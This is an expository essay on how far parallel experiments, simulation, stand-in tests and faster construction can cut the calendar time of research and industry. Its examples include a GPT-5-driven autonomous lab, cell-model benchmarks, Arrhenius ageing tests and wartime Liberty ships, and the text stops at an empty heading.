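She needs fewer rounds if a reliable theory of the material first narrows the range to, say, a thousand settings. Running one test per round then takes ten rounds instead of 20, and running 999 tests at once takes only one round. Knowing that much in advance saves as many rounds as squaring p + 1, so a very capable AI might save more time by predicting results than by using more benches.

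### How many rounds a learner needs

Computer scientists study this question under the name *limited adaptivity*, asking how well a learner can do if it may look at its results only a few times before the end. The answer varies enormously between problems.

Some problems need very few rounds. One example is finding which of n coins is most likely to land heads, when each coin's chance is unknown. The coins could stand for drugs and the tosses for patients. In *Learning with Limited Rounds of Adaptivity* (2017), Agarwal, Agarwal, Assadi and Khanna compared learners who toss coins in rounds with learners who can see each result before choosing the next toss. They proved that log* n rounds are enough to match the best possible worst-case number of tosses, up to a constant factor, and that the number of rounds required grows in proportion to log* n. The learner has to know in advance roughly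 how much more likely the best coin is to land heads than the second best.

Log* n is how many times one must take the base-2 logarithm, starting with n, to reach 1 or less. For 65,536 coins it is four, because the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1. Five rounds are enough for any number of coins with fewer than about 19,000 digits, which covers every practical case.

At the other extreme, imagine a million sealed boxes, each containing the number of the next box to open. Following a chain of 20 boxes one at a time takes 20 rounds. Opening another thousand boxes at random in each round will usually save no rounds, because each batch has only a one in a thousand chance of including the next box. Opening all million at once would take one round.

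Comparing finished drug candidates is like comparing the coins, and finding the highest safe dose is like the engineer's search. Working out what causes a disease can be more like opening the boxes, because biologists often do not know which question to ask until they have answered the previous one. So parallel experiments help most when researchers already know which options to test.

### Testing several factors together

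A *factorial design* tests combinations of several factors in the same round, as the farmer does with eight plots that combine two seeds, two fertilisers and two watering schedules. In a full design with k factors at two levels each, researchers test all 2^k combinations. To estimate the effect of the fertiliser, the farmer compares the average of the four plots that got one kind with the average of the four that got the other. Both groups have the same mix of seeds and watering schedules, so the average effects of those two factors cancel out.

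The design is efficient because every plot counts towards all three comparisons. If the farmer changed one thing at a time, comparing averages of four plots would require four standard plots and four more for each of the three changes, or 16 in total.

Changing one thing at a time can also miss combinations that work only together. Take a reaction with these invented yields:

| | No catalyst | Catalyst |
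|---|---|---|
| Cool | 40% | 38% |
| Hot | 35% | 70% |

A chemist who tries heat alone and the catalyst alone will conclude that neither helps. Testing all four combinations side by side takes no longer and reveals the 70 per cent yield. Statisticians call this kind of effect an interaction.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because 20 factors with two settings each have more than a million combinations. Researchers can instead test a carefully chosen fraction of them. Eight tests are enough to estimate the separate effects of seven such factors if interactions between the factors are negligible. If they aren't, an apparent benefit from one ingredient may really come from two others working together, and the researchers need another round to find out which. A factorial design can therefore combine many rounds into one, but reducing it to a practical number of tests often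 makes some further rounds necessary.

### What automated laboratories have achieved

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, a 2025 review by Adesiji and colleagues, collected published comparisons between such programs and simpler strategies, such as choosing experiments at random. The median "acceleration factor" was 6, meaning the program needed a sixth as many experiments to reach the same result.

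That figure counts experiments, not days, so it means a shorter wait only if the experiments would otherwise have run one after another. The comparison is also with random choice, which is easier to beat than an experienced chemist.

The largest recent example with published details comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs an automated laboratory in Boston. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how they used OpenAI's model GPT-5 to try to make cell-free protein production cheaper. The ingredients include DNA, liquid from broken-open bacteria, salts, sugars and many other chemicals, which interact in ways that are hard to predict. GPT-5 designed plates with 78 different mixtures, each repeated four times. Robots prepared the plates and measured how much fluorescent protein each mixture produced.

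| Round | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any results |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Some ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Better DNA and cell extract, internet access, data tools and a paper on the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | A scoring system for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

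The rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures, but the paper reports 29,527 for the same 480 plates. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.

Twenty ingredients at five possible amounts each would allow about 95 trillion mixtures, so even testing thousands per round could cover only a tiny part of them. GPT-5 therefore had to use the results of each round to choose the mixtures for the next.

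The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698. It also produced 27 per cent more protein per litre. The lowest cost fell in every round, so the later rounds found improvements that the first, very large one had missed.

The six rounds took six months. Most reactions ran for 20 hours, so if all the plates in a round had incubated together, the six incubations would have taken five days, or about 3 per cent of the total. Reaction time alone would therefore have allowed many more rounds. The last three rounds were faster, taking two months in all, but that was still about 20 days each. Some of the remaining time went into preparing ingredients, testing stock solutions by hand and buying new chemicals. When the laboratory was busy, plates that should have come out after 20 hours sometimes stayed in for 30.

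OpenAI says that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences and that autonomous laboratories are a way to remove it. This experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Robots ran a huge number of reactions in each round, but each round still took far longer than the reactions themselves.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, cautions against giving AI all the credit. Costs and yields improved sharply in round 4, just after the staff had switched to a different DNA template, improved the cell extract and given the model the record-holders' paper. Smith and colleagues also took the figures for the previous record from that paper instead of reproducing them in their own laboratory. A fairer test would compare GPT-5 with a standard search algorithm given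 the same ingredients and number of plates.

The results for individual ingredients need similar caution. In the last round, mixtures with the chemical spermidine produced a median of 0.253 grams of protein per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. But GPT-5 chose which mixtures got spermidine, and those may have been better in other ways, so the difference is weaker evidence that spermidine helps than it would be in a balanced factorial design. Smith and colleagues call such explanations plausible but say they need further experiments.

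The recipe may not work as well for other proteins. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve others, a standard laboratory gel showed only six, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### When researchers outnumber the useful tasks

Automating research could create far more researchers than anyone can keep usefully busy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers.

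Standard growth models say that enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Chan and colleagues use a common version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. Estimates from three areas of AI research average 1.01 for β and 1.40 for λ.

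With those values, 10,000 times as many researchers would make progress about 400,000 times as fast. By one measure, software quality now doubles roughly every 4.5 months, so at that speed it would double every 30 seconds. Chan and colleagues instead start from today's pace, leave out shortages of computers and data, and warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few per cent a year. A shortage of computers would certainly prevent the 30-second doubling, but even with unlimited computers, nobody could train a new model, test it and learn from the results in half a minute.

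Trammell proposes to fix this by adding "parallelization technology", meaning the tools that let people or AIs divide research, carry out the parts, coordinate them and combine the results. The effective amount of research is then the raw inputs or the amount these tools can put to use, whichever is smaller. If a company has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, hiring another million doesn't increase its effective amount of research. In his robot factory example, an accurate simulator of the production line would increase the amount of research input that can be used. Software that coordinates a team of AI agents does the same for programming.

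What happens after AI takes over research depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

1. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the standard models still hold.
2. If it improves more slowly than the inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances, progress still explodes, but more slowly.
3. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth will not keep accelerating.

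Chan and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much the ceiling could matter. With no ceiling, each doubling of software quality takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. If the ceiling already binds and each doubling lets a company use only 80 per cent more researchers, each doubling takes 88 per cent as long as the last, and progress takes almost three years to become ten times as fast. If each doubling lets the company use only 65 per cent more researchers, progress does not accelerate at all. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show that a fairly small difference in how quickly coordination improves could determine whether progress accelerates.

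AI research can only go so fast, partly because training runs and experiments contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but shortening each run takes faster chips or better methods. A company also cannot avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that merely storing every possible version of a model with ten trillion parameters would take a device too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

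Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a related limit in the time between one AI system and its successor. His model uses the ratio of how much an improvement in AI helps later research to how quickly further progress gets harder. If this ratio is two and a development cycle takes three months, the effect of a small extra improvement can double at most once every three months, however much research the company does in the meantime. Burtsev adds that limits on parallel work may slow progress before the length of the cycle does.

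Trammell gives several reasons why the ceiling might matter less for AI. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs immediately. He expects this to produce a large but limited one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Raising the ceiling further is a research problem that is also subject to a ceiling.

Copies also tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, though today's AI teams are much less diverse.

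A more serious objection is that AI researchers may become smarter as well as more numerous. Trammell accepts that better judgement about what to try could speed up research without more researchers. In the engineer's search, this would be like starting with a thousand settings instead of a million. His ceiling applies to the gains from adding researchers, which most models of self-improving AI treat as the main source of acceleration.

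The ceiling also does not limit Forethought's loop in which robots build more robots and factories, because making more of the same thing needs no new ideas.

The ceiling is hard to locate from past growth. Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up with the number of researchers, so past growth mostly shows what happens when researchers are the scarce input. He proposes an experiment in which increasingly large teams of AI agents work for a fixed time on the same problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT more efficient to train. This could show when extra agents begin to duplicate work or get in each other's way, and how far better coordination tools postpone that point.

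Progress also slows as the easy improvements run out, which is hard to distinguish from the effect of having too little time. One way to separate the two effects would be to give ten agents ten days and a hundred agents one day. Both teams would have a hundred agent-days, so if the larger team got less far, the shortage of time would be the likely reason. Trammell's full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests examining past improvements to NanoGPT. If each works without the others, researchers could have found them all at once. If some help only in combination with earlier ones, those probably had to come in sequence.

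## How far simulation and faster stand-in tests can replace the real test

Researchers can skip a round of experiments if a computer simulation or a stand-in test can predict its result well enough. Engineers have relied on both for decades, with much more success in some fields than in others.

### When a simulation saves time

A simulation saves calendar time if three conditions hold. People must know the laws that govern the process, or have enough past results to predict new ones without knowing those laws. The simulation must finish sooner than the real process would. And people must be able to find the simulation's errors without repeating the slow test every time.

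Simulating how a protein folds can take far longer than the folding itself, even though physicists know the laws that govern its atoms well. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and some small ones fold within a millisecond. Around 2010, Anton, a supercomputer built solely for such simulations, could calculate only about 16 microseconds of a small protein's motion per day, so a millisecond took about two months. AlphaFold avoids this problem by predicting only the finished shape, without simulating the folding.

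The number of real tests a simulation can replace depends partly on whether engineers can tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose a simulation gives the right answer for 90 designs out of 100. If an engineer can't accept any mistakes and doesn't know which 10 answers are wrong, she has to test all 100 designs. A simulation that is right about only 70 but flags the other 30 as doubtful would save her 70 tests.

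### Aircraft wings

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) approximately solves the equations for air flowing over a wing, which have been known since the nineteenth century. The smallest eddies around a whole aircraft are too fine to calculate, so engineers approximate their effects with simpler formulas adjusted to match measurements.

Boeing (2003) described the effect on the 7E7, the airliner it later renamed the 787. Mike Bair, the senior vice president in charge, said the company had tested more than 50 wing configurations in wind tunnels for the 767 and would probably test no more than a dozen for the 7E7. Aviation Week's *Boeing Maps Out Wind-Tunnel Testing for 7E7* gives 50 to 60 wings for the 767. Although the dozen was a plan rather than a final count, and the number of wings does not measure hours in the tunnel, a cut of about three quarters would be large.

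Boeing continued to use wind tunnels. Griffiths and Wright, in *Performance Testing with High Productivity in a Low Speed Flight Reynolds Number*, describe tests of the 787's wing in its take-off and landing settings, which the company wanted to check before it fixed the design. They calculate that 1 per cent more lift for the same drag at take-off lets the aircraft carry 2,800 pounds more payload, so even a small error can matter to an airline. When Boeing developed the 777X, it again checked its CFD predictions with tunnel tests.

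A wind tunnel test is also a stand-in. For air to flow around a small model as it does around a full-sized aircraft, certain ratios must match, including the Reynolds number, which compares the air's momentum with its viscosity. For the 777, engineers tested models at Reynolds numbers of 3 to 16 million and extrapolated the results to cruising flight, where the number is 40 to 50 million. They could then check the extrapolation when the aircraft flew.

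Boeing ran fewer wing tests for the 787 than for the 767, but the project took longer. The 767 went from launch to airline service in about four years, from 1978 to 1982, while the 787 took seven and a half, from 2004 to 2011. Much of the delay came from problems with suppliers and assembly. But in 2009 a load test on the ground revealed an unexpected weakness where the wing joins the body, and the first flight was delayed by more than five months. Boeing had built that structure largely from carbon-fibre composite, and the industry had far less experience with composite airliners than with aluminium ones.

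### Protein structures

AlphaFold was trained on about 170,000 measured protein structures. It gives a confidence score for each part of a protein, so biologists have some idea where not to trust it. In 2021, its confident predictions covered about 58 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, while measured structures covered about 17 per cent.

Software that predicts protein structures has replaced some laboratory work, mostly finding the overall shape of a single protein, which often required growing a crystal and measuring how it scattered X-rays. Biologists who need only the general shape can now often skip this step, but they usually still have to take measurements if they need to know exactly how a drug sits in the protein or how the protein changes shape as it works.

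Predicting a protein's shape also doesn't show whether a cell will make it. McCarty writes that if researchers move a gene from the plant *Arabidopsis* into *E. coli*, nobody really knows whether the bacterium will produce a working protein until someone tries it. Computer-designed proteins have to be tested the same way. For a chain of 1,000 amino acids, a laboratory has to obtain DNA 3,000 letters long, put it into cells and isolate what they make.

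In AIntibody, a recent antibody design competition, computation replaced several rounds of mutation and selection, but not the final measurement. Entrants had 14 days to submit designs for each task, and the organisers then made the antibodies and measured them. According to Aureka (2026), the company that won one of the tasks, its best design bound the target about 2,000 times as tightly as the antibody it started from.

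The target was part of the spike protein of the virus that causes COVID-19, one of the most thoroughly studied proteins, and the organisers also supplied screening data. The result is therefore less helpful for predicting how much time AI would save on a protein that nobody has studied. Aureka argues that the contest was harder because every entrant could learn from the same public data, which may be true of beating the other teams.

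### Robots

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* cites AIs that learned to pilot robots, sometimes entirely in simulation, as a case where thinking makes tests unnecessary. It gives no figures.

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a huge number of trials, and a computer can run thousands of simulated robots at once. The laws of motion are well known, but engineers usually don't know exactly how slippery a surface is or how quickly a particular motor responds. A controller trained with the wrong values may fail on the real machine. One remedy is to vary these values at random during training, so that the controller learns to handle all of them. Another is to measure the real robot and correct the simulation.

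In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, relying mainly on random variation in the simulation. The controller got about 13,000 years of simulated practice within months. A conventional program worked out which faces to turn. The real hand succeeded 60 per cent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, and 20 per cent of the time on the hardest scrambles, which needed 26.

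Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, did better in 2023. Its controller practised in simulation for under an hour on one workstation, and the researchers used a small amount of real flight data to correct the simulation. Swift then won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. But it had trained only for that track, and it could not recover from a crash, which human pilots sometimes can. Both results are several years old, so they don't mark the limit of what simulated training can do.

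Because a race lasts only about a minute, the researchers find out the same afternoon if the drone has learned something false in simulation. They needed simulation only to replace practice, since they could still run the real test.

### Models of cells

Biologists have no equations that describe a whole cell, and no archive of its responses as complete as the one AlphaFold learned from. They do have a growing number of gene perturbation experiments, in which they turn one gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of others changes. Several AI models now try to predict the results for genes that nobody has perturbed yet.

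An early success was GEARS, which *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* introduced in 2023. The paper reported that GEARS beat the alternatives, including an older AI model and a rule that always predicts no change. Later researchers compared it with stronger alternatives.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders compared GEARS and six other AI models with rules too simple to represent much real biology (*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, 2025). One test used an experiment in which researchers had increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The AI models learned from all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. For each pair, the simple rule combined the two genes' separate effects. If turning up gene A doubles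 the activity of a third gene, and turning up gene B triples it, the rule predicts that turning up both will raise it sixfold.

All seven AI models had substantially larger errors than this rule. The error was the distance between predicted and measured activity across the 1,000 most active genes, and other measures of error gave the same overall result.

A rule that combines single effects can't predict which pairs will behave surprisingly, and those are the pairs biologists most want to know about in advance. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such surprises among 124,000 possible ones. None of the AI models they tested was better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change from untreated cells.

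None of the models could consistently beat the average of the training results for single genes whose perturbation was not in their training data. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025), by Wong, Hill and Moccia at Pfizer, also reports that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema*, which covers ten datasets, reports that averages did about as well as three established models.

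Part of the dispute is about how to score the models. Almost any perturbation may change cells in some of the same ways, perhaps because it stresses them, so a model that has learned only this shared response can look accurate. In slides for a 2025 workshop at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber showed that these shared changes inflate one popular score.

Miller and colleagues reply that poor measures can also hide what a good model has learned. In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, they use 14 datasets to test whether each of 13 measures separates predictions that ought to do well from ones that ought to do badly. Mean squared error, one of the most common measures, often fails this test. On the measures that pass, the AI models beat the average, the no-change rule and a linear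 model, and sometimes even the rule that combines single effects.

The reply is fair, but beating an average is a low bar for anyone who hopes to skip an experiment. *Where Simple Baselines Fail* suggests splitting up the question, because simple rules nearly solve about 40 per cent of the cases it examined, while other cases have real patterns that the rules miss. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review of the field, calls the matter undecided.

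Results from 2026 have not settled how far simulation can replace the real test. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that no design was best on every dataset and measure. In October 2026, Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets in *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models*. The best overall was a random forest, a fairly old and simple kind of machine learning, which used a public catalogue of gene functions.

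Panagopoulos and colleagues also found a mistake in how researchers often test these models. Many models predict a single average cell, and the testing software copies that prediction to match the number of real cells. A statistical test then treats the copies as independent evidence. With 100 copies and 100 untreated cells, this multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6, although the copies add no information. On one measure, changing how many genes counted towards the score changed the winner in up to 87 per cent of comparisons.

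The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, held a public contest in 2025 to seek a clearer answer. The institute measured the effects of 300 perturbations in about 300,000 stem cells and kept some of the results secret. More than 1,200 teams entered. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports progress in telling perturbations apart, but almost all the models did worse than the baseline on average error across all genes. The winners added simple statistics from the training data to their AI model because AI alone did not reliably beat those statistics.

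The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict responses in six kinds of cell without seeing any perturbation data from them, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, has announced that it won, and it credits a collection of perturbation experiments in more than 200 cell lines. Illumina says its predictions came closest to the measurements, but its announcement does not give the size of the remaining error.

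Other developers are also optimistic. Google's *CellGemma* claims that the model of that name captures nearly 50 per cent more of the biological signal than a simple average, and that it helped find drugs that make resistant tumour cells vulnerable to an immune therapy. Xaira Therapeutics says its model, trained on 25.6 million perturbed cells, makes accurate predictions for cell types it has never seen. These are companies' accounts of their own products. Turbine, which entered the 2025 contest, is more guarded. It thinks a model with relevant data can come close to a laboratory's reproducibility for some effects, but says its own experiments show that models still cannot apply what they learn from one kind of test to another.

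Even an excellent model would save less calendar time than its speed suggests. Researchers can already perturb thousands of genes in one experiment by changing different genes in different cells and sorting out the results afterwards. Simulating that experiment would save a lot of money but only one round of waiting. A model would help more when each experiment depends on the last, or when the experiment is impossible because the cells do not survive outside the body.

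### Ageing electronics in an oven

A company that wants a chip to last ten years can't run every new design for ten years before selling it, so engineers age some chips faster by heating them. Many of the processes that wear out a chip involve atoms moving or reacting, and an atom needs a certain amount of energy before it can do either. In a hotter chip, more atoms have that energy at any moment. The Arrhenius equation gives the resulting speedup:

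acceleration factor = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

Ea is the activation energy, the energy an atom needs, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The temperatures are in kelvin, so a chip that runs at 55 °C in use and 125 °C in the oven has T_use = 328 and T_test = 398. If the activation energy is 0.7 eV, the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours (about six weeks) in the oven are equivalent to nearly nine years of use.

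The answer depends heavily on the activation energy, as the same 1,000 hours show:

| Activation energy | Acceleration factor | Equivalent time in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 eV | 22 | 2.6 years |
| 0.6 eV | 42 | 4.8 years |
| 0.7 eV | 78 | 8.9 years |
| 0.8 eV | 145 | 16.5 years |
| 1.0 eV | 501 | 57 years |

Engineers can estimate the activation energy by ageing chips at two temperatures. If a typical chip fails after 1,000 hours at 125 °C and after 300 hours at 150 °C, the Arrhenius equation gives 0.7 eV. They still have to assume that the same value holds at 55 °C, where they have not tested chips to failure.

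Testing more chips cannot replace heating them, just as enrolling more patients does not shorten a fixed follow-up. Running 78,000 chips at 55 °C for an hour gives as many chip-hours as running one for nearly nine years, but it will miss a connection that starts to wear out in the fifth year. A large sample does help in estimating the failure rate. If 300 chips all survive 1,000 hours in the oven, an engineer can be about 95 per cent sure that fewer than 1 per cent would fail in the equivalent period of normal use, provided the acceleration factor is right.

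The method fails when heat causes a different kind of breakdown from the one that occurs in use. Metal parts may corrode in damp air, but a dry oven drives the moisture away, so the chips look more durable than they are. Solder joints often crack from daily warming and cooling, which steady heat does not imitate. In some transistors, damage from fast-moving electrons is worse when the chip is cold. The oven can also make chips look less durable than they are, because a plastic package may soften at a temperature it would never reach in use and break a wire that would have held for decades.

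General Electric relied on an accelerated test when it designed a new refrigerator compressor in the 1980s. Its engineers ran about 600 compressors for two months under harsh conditions meant to imitate five years of use, and reported no failures. In customers' homes, compressors began to fail after little more than a year. The company took a $450 million charge in 1988 and replaced more than a million of them. The test had produced a warning, because technicians who opened the test compressors had seen signs of wear.

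### What it takes to trust a substitute

People can trust a substitute only after comparing it with slow results of some kind, so it tends to save the most time on problems that resemble ones already measured. Boeing could calculate the airflow over a new wing because it had decades of wind tunnel and flight data, but it had much less data for a composite wing joint. In the tests of cell models by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, training on millions of unperturbed cells helped only a little. The most accurate method was a simple linear model trained on perturbations in a different cell line, and it did best on genes that behaved similarly in both lines.

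Swift is a partial exception, since it needed very little real flight data. But its simulator used laws of motion that physicists had tested on other objects for more than three centuries. If the same law governs two problems, results that took a long time to obtain for one can help with the other, even when the problems look nothing alike. A very capable AI might gain the most from finding general laws, because it could then reuse old measurements on new problems. It would still need some evidence that the law held in the new conditions.

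Kelly was right that a simulated cell has to be checked against real ones, but how long that takes depends on the kind of data. Cells respond to most perturbations within days, and the experiments rarely depend on one another, so money can buy many results quickly. In October 2026, Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) announced $1.8 billion for data, computing and new instruments to train cell models.

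For an outcome as slow as five-year cancer remission, a faster stand-in test saves time only from the second treatment onward, because the first must go through the full test to show that the stand-in works. In an invented example, a company tests 20 treatments one after another, and each full test takes five years, for a total of 100 years. If the first test also shows that a three-month measurement predicts the five-year result, the other 19 treatments take three months each, and the whole series takes just under ten years. But the measurement may not predict the result for a treatment that works in a completely different way, so that treatment may need the five-year test again.

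## How short construction and manufacturing lead times can become

A good simulation may let engineers choose a factory's design in an afternoon, but someone still has to build the factory. Construction time depends partly on how much the owner will pay. The *time–cost curve* relates a project's speed to its cost.

### What hurrying costs

Builders who hurry pay for overtime, express freight and mistakes, and their larger crews get in each other's way. But a slow project also costs money every month, in rent, interest and managers' salaries. An invented formula combines the two:

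C(T) = aT + b/(T − F)

C is the total cost, T is the duration in months and F is the floor. Each month the project stays open costs a, and b determines how steeply the cost of hurrying rises as T approaches F. The table assumes a floor of 12 months, with a = 2 and b = 72, and gives costs in millions of dollars.

| Duration in months | Cost of staying open | Cost of hurrying | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
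| 36 | 72 | 3 | 75 |
| 24 | 48 | 6 | 54 |
| 18 | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| 15 | 30 | 24 | 54 |
| 13 | 26 | 72 | 98 |
| 12.5 | 25 | 144 | 169 |

The project costs least when it lasts F + √(b/a), or 18 months. A company that planned to take 36 months could save $27 million by finishing in 18. Going from 18 months to 13 would cost an extra $50 million, and no amount of money would shorten the project to 12.

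Management scholars have written mostly about the part of the curve where going faster costs more. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, call this *time compression diseconomies* and illustrate it with a joke about an American who asks a British lord how to grow such a fine lawn. The American is sure he can manage the soil, the seed and the watering, but the lord adds that he must keep it up for five centuries.

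More formally, they describe it as the law of diminishing returns with time as the fixed input. MBA students may not learn as much in one year as in two, even if the school doubles everything else. A company that spends $10 million a year on research for four years typically gains more know-how than one that spends $20 million a year for two.

Dierickx and Cool were interested in this because it protects established companies. A rival can buy machines, but has to build up know-how and customers' trust over time. They also describe how Canon got round the problem by designing copiers that needed less service, so it did not have to match Xerox's extensive service network.

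According to Brooks's law, adding people to a late software project makes it later, as well as more expensive. In Brooks's example, three programmers have four months to do 12 person-months of work, but the first quarter of it takes two months instead of one. That leaves nine person-months of work and two months to do it, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them.

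After that month, seven person-months of work remain, which five trained people could finish in about six weeks. That is still two or three weeks sooner than the original three would have finished alone. But the team also has to divide the work again and test more pieces together, and the number of pairs who may need to coordinate has risen from 3 to 10. If this extra work takes more than three person-months, the project finishes later than it would have with three people. Brooks expected it to cancel out the time saved, though he called his law an outrageous oversimplification. Effectiviology's *Brooks’ Law* quotes his warning that adding still more people would lead to a worse product and a later finish than rescheduling with the original three.

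### Oil and gas projects that went too slowly

These arguments suggest that companies usually have to pay for speed. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018) tested this in *Time compression (dis)economies*, using 459 oil and gas investment projects worldwide from 1997 to 2010. They estimated each project's time–cost elasticity, which measures how much its cost would change if the company went faster.

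Going faster would have saved money on an estimated 88 per cent of the projects. The average saving from finishing one month sooner was $6.3 million per project. Only about 12 per cent faced time compression diseconomies, where going faster would have cost more. Most companies were therefore taking longer than the cheapest duration on the curve, like the one that planned on 36 months.

More experienced managers and larger companies tended to use time more efficiently, as did projects in richer and more politically stable countries. None of these factors changes how fast steel cools or a drill cuts rock, so the pattern is good evidence that some of the delay can be removed.

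The study does not show that the minimum lead time is short, or that there is no minimum. It estimates how much a company would save by finishing a project one month sooner than its actual pace allows, which is little help in estimating the cost of cutting the project's duration by 90 per cent. In the invented example, the company saves almost $2 million by finishing in 35 months instead of 36, but it can never finish in 12. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida write that their results do not rule out time compression diseconomies, which they found to be less common than other researchers had assumed.

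Estimates like these are also hard to interpret because trouble makes a project both slow and expensive. If a drilling crew hits unexpectedly hard rock, the project will run late and over budget, but telling everyone to hurry would not have made it cheaper.

Oil companies have not generally become faster since then. According to Global Energy Monitor, conventional fields that started production in 2025 took more than 15 years from discovery, 3.1 times as long as fields used to take. That time includes periods without any construction, and the organisation attributes the delays partly to regulation and nervous investors, as well as to more difficult reservoirs. Offshore's *Cycles times are now longer* reports that companies still finish sooner when they copy a standard design or develop a field in phases.

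### Liberty ships

Wartime shipbuilding shows how much a determined government can shorten a familiar job. The United States built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, simple cargo vessels, between 1941 and 1945. The first was launched in September 1941 after 150 days of construction in a shipyard that workers were still building, according to *Liberty Ship SS Robert E. Peary built in 4 days, 15 hours*. Ships averaged 70 days across the whole programme, according to the French Ministry of Culture's *Liberty ship*.

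A yard in Richmond, California, set the record in November 1942, when it launched the Robert E. Peary four days and 15½ hours after laying the keel. Workers finished the ship three days later. Naval Gazing (2021) describes the build as a one-off propaganda exercise that relied on extensive prefabrication and massive resources.

The Peary's seven and a half days were counted from the laying of the keel, but crews had already built large sections of the ship by then. An average Liberty ship took 592,000 hours of labour, according to SS John W. Brown's *The Yards That Built Liberty Ships*. Doing that much work in seven and a half days would have required more than 3,200 people working on the ship at all times, day and night.

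The ordinary improvement in shipbuilding times is more impressive than the record. The average time on the slipway fell by 80 per cent between a yard's first round of ships and its tenth. That is a fall of about 38 per cent each time the number of rounds doubled, assuming a constant rate of improvement. By mid-1943, Oregon Shipbuilding was taking 17 days per round.

At Richmond, costs fell along with construction time, as Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler’s Blockade* reports. But the yards had to learn to build ships faster by building them, which took many months. They also started with a British design, an old and well-understood type of steam engine, and a steel industry that could supply more than 3,000 tons per hull. Building quickly also carried risks, since some of the welded hulls cracked and a few ships broke in two.

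### Tesla's Shanghai factory

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* (2019) reports that Tesla took 168 working days to get from permits to an electricity connection. The magazine calls this about six months, but at five working days a week it is almost eight. The whole project took longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | Tesla announces its deal with the city |
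| December 2018 | Preparatory work starts on the site |
| January 2019 | Tesla breaks ground |
| October 2019 | The first power line opens, and Tesla is making trial cars |
| 30 December 2019 | Tesla hands 15 cars to employees |

The first delivery came just under a year after the ground-breaking and more than 14 months after the deal. That is still very fast for a car factory. Tesla told investors that the plant had cost about 65 per cent less than its American production line for the same car, according to My Central Oregon's *Tesla says its new Gigafactory in China is 'ready for production'* (2019). Lower Chinese construction costs probably account for part of the difference.

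Tesla already had a finished car design, and it had learned from a difficult attempt to increase production of the same model in California in 2018. The contractor was a unit of a state-owned construction company. An analyst quoted by Bloomberg Businessweek was surprised by how quickly Tesla got land, loans from state banks and official approval. There was still some delay at the end, when Electrek reported that the factory was ready for production but was waiting for another government approval.

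*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on how fast automated industry could grow, cites the 168 days as current best practice. It says most factories take one to two years to build, and suggests that robots working around the clock with better logistics could build one in three to six months. That may well be possible for the structure, but the Shanghai factory took most of a year to deliver its first cars, even with a finished design and a government eager to help.

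### The first Colossus data centre

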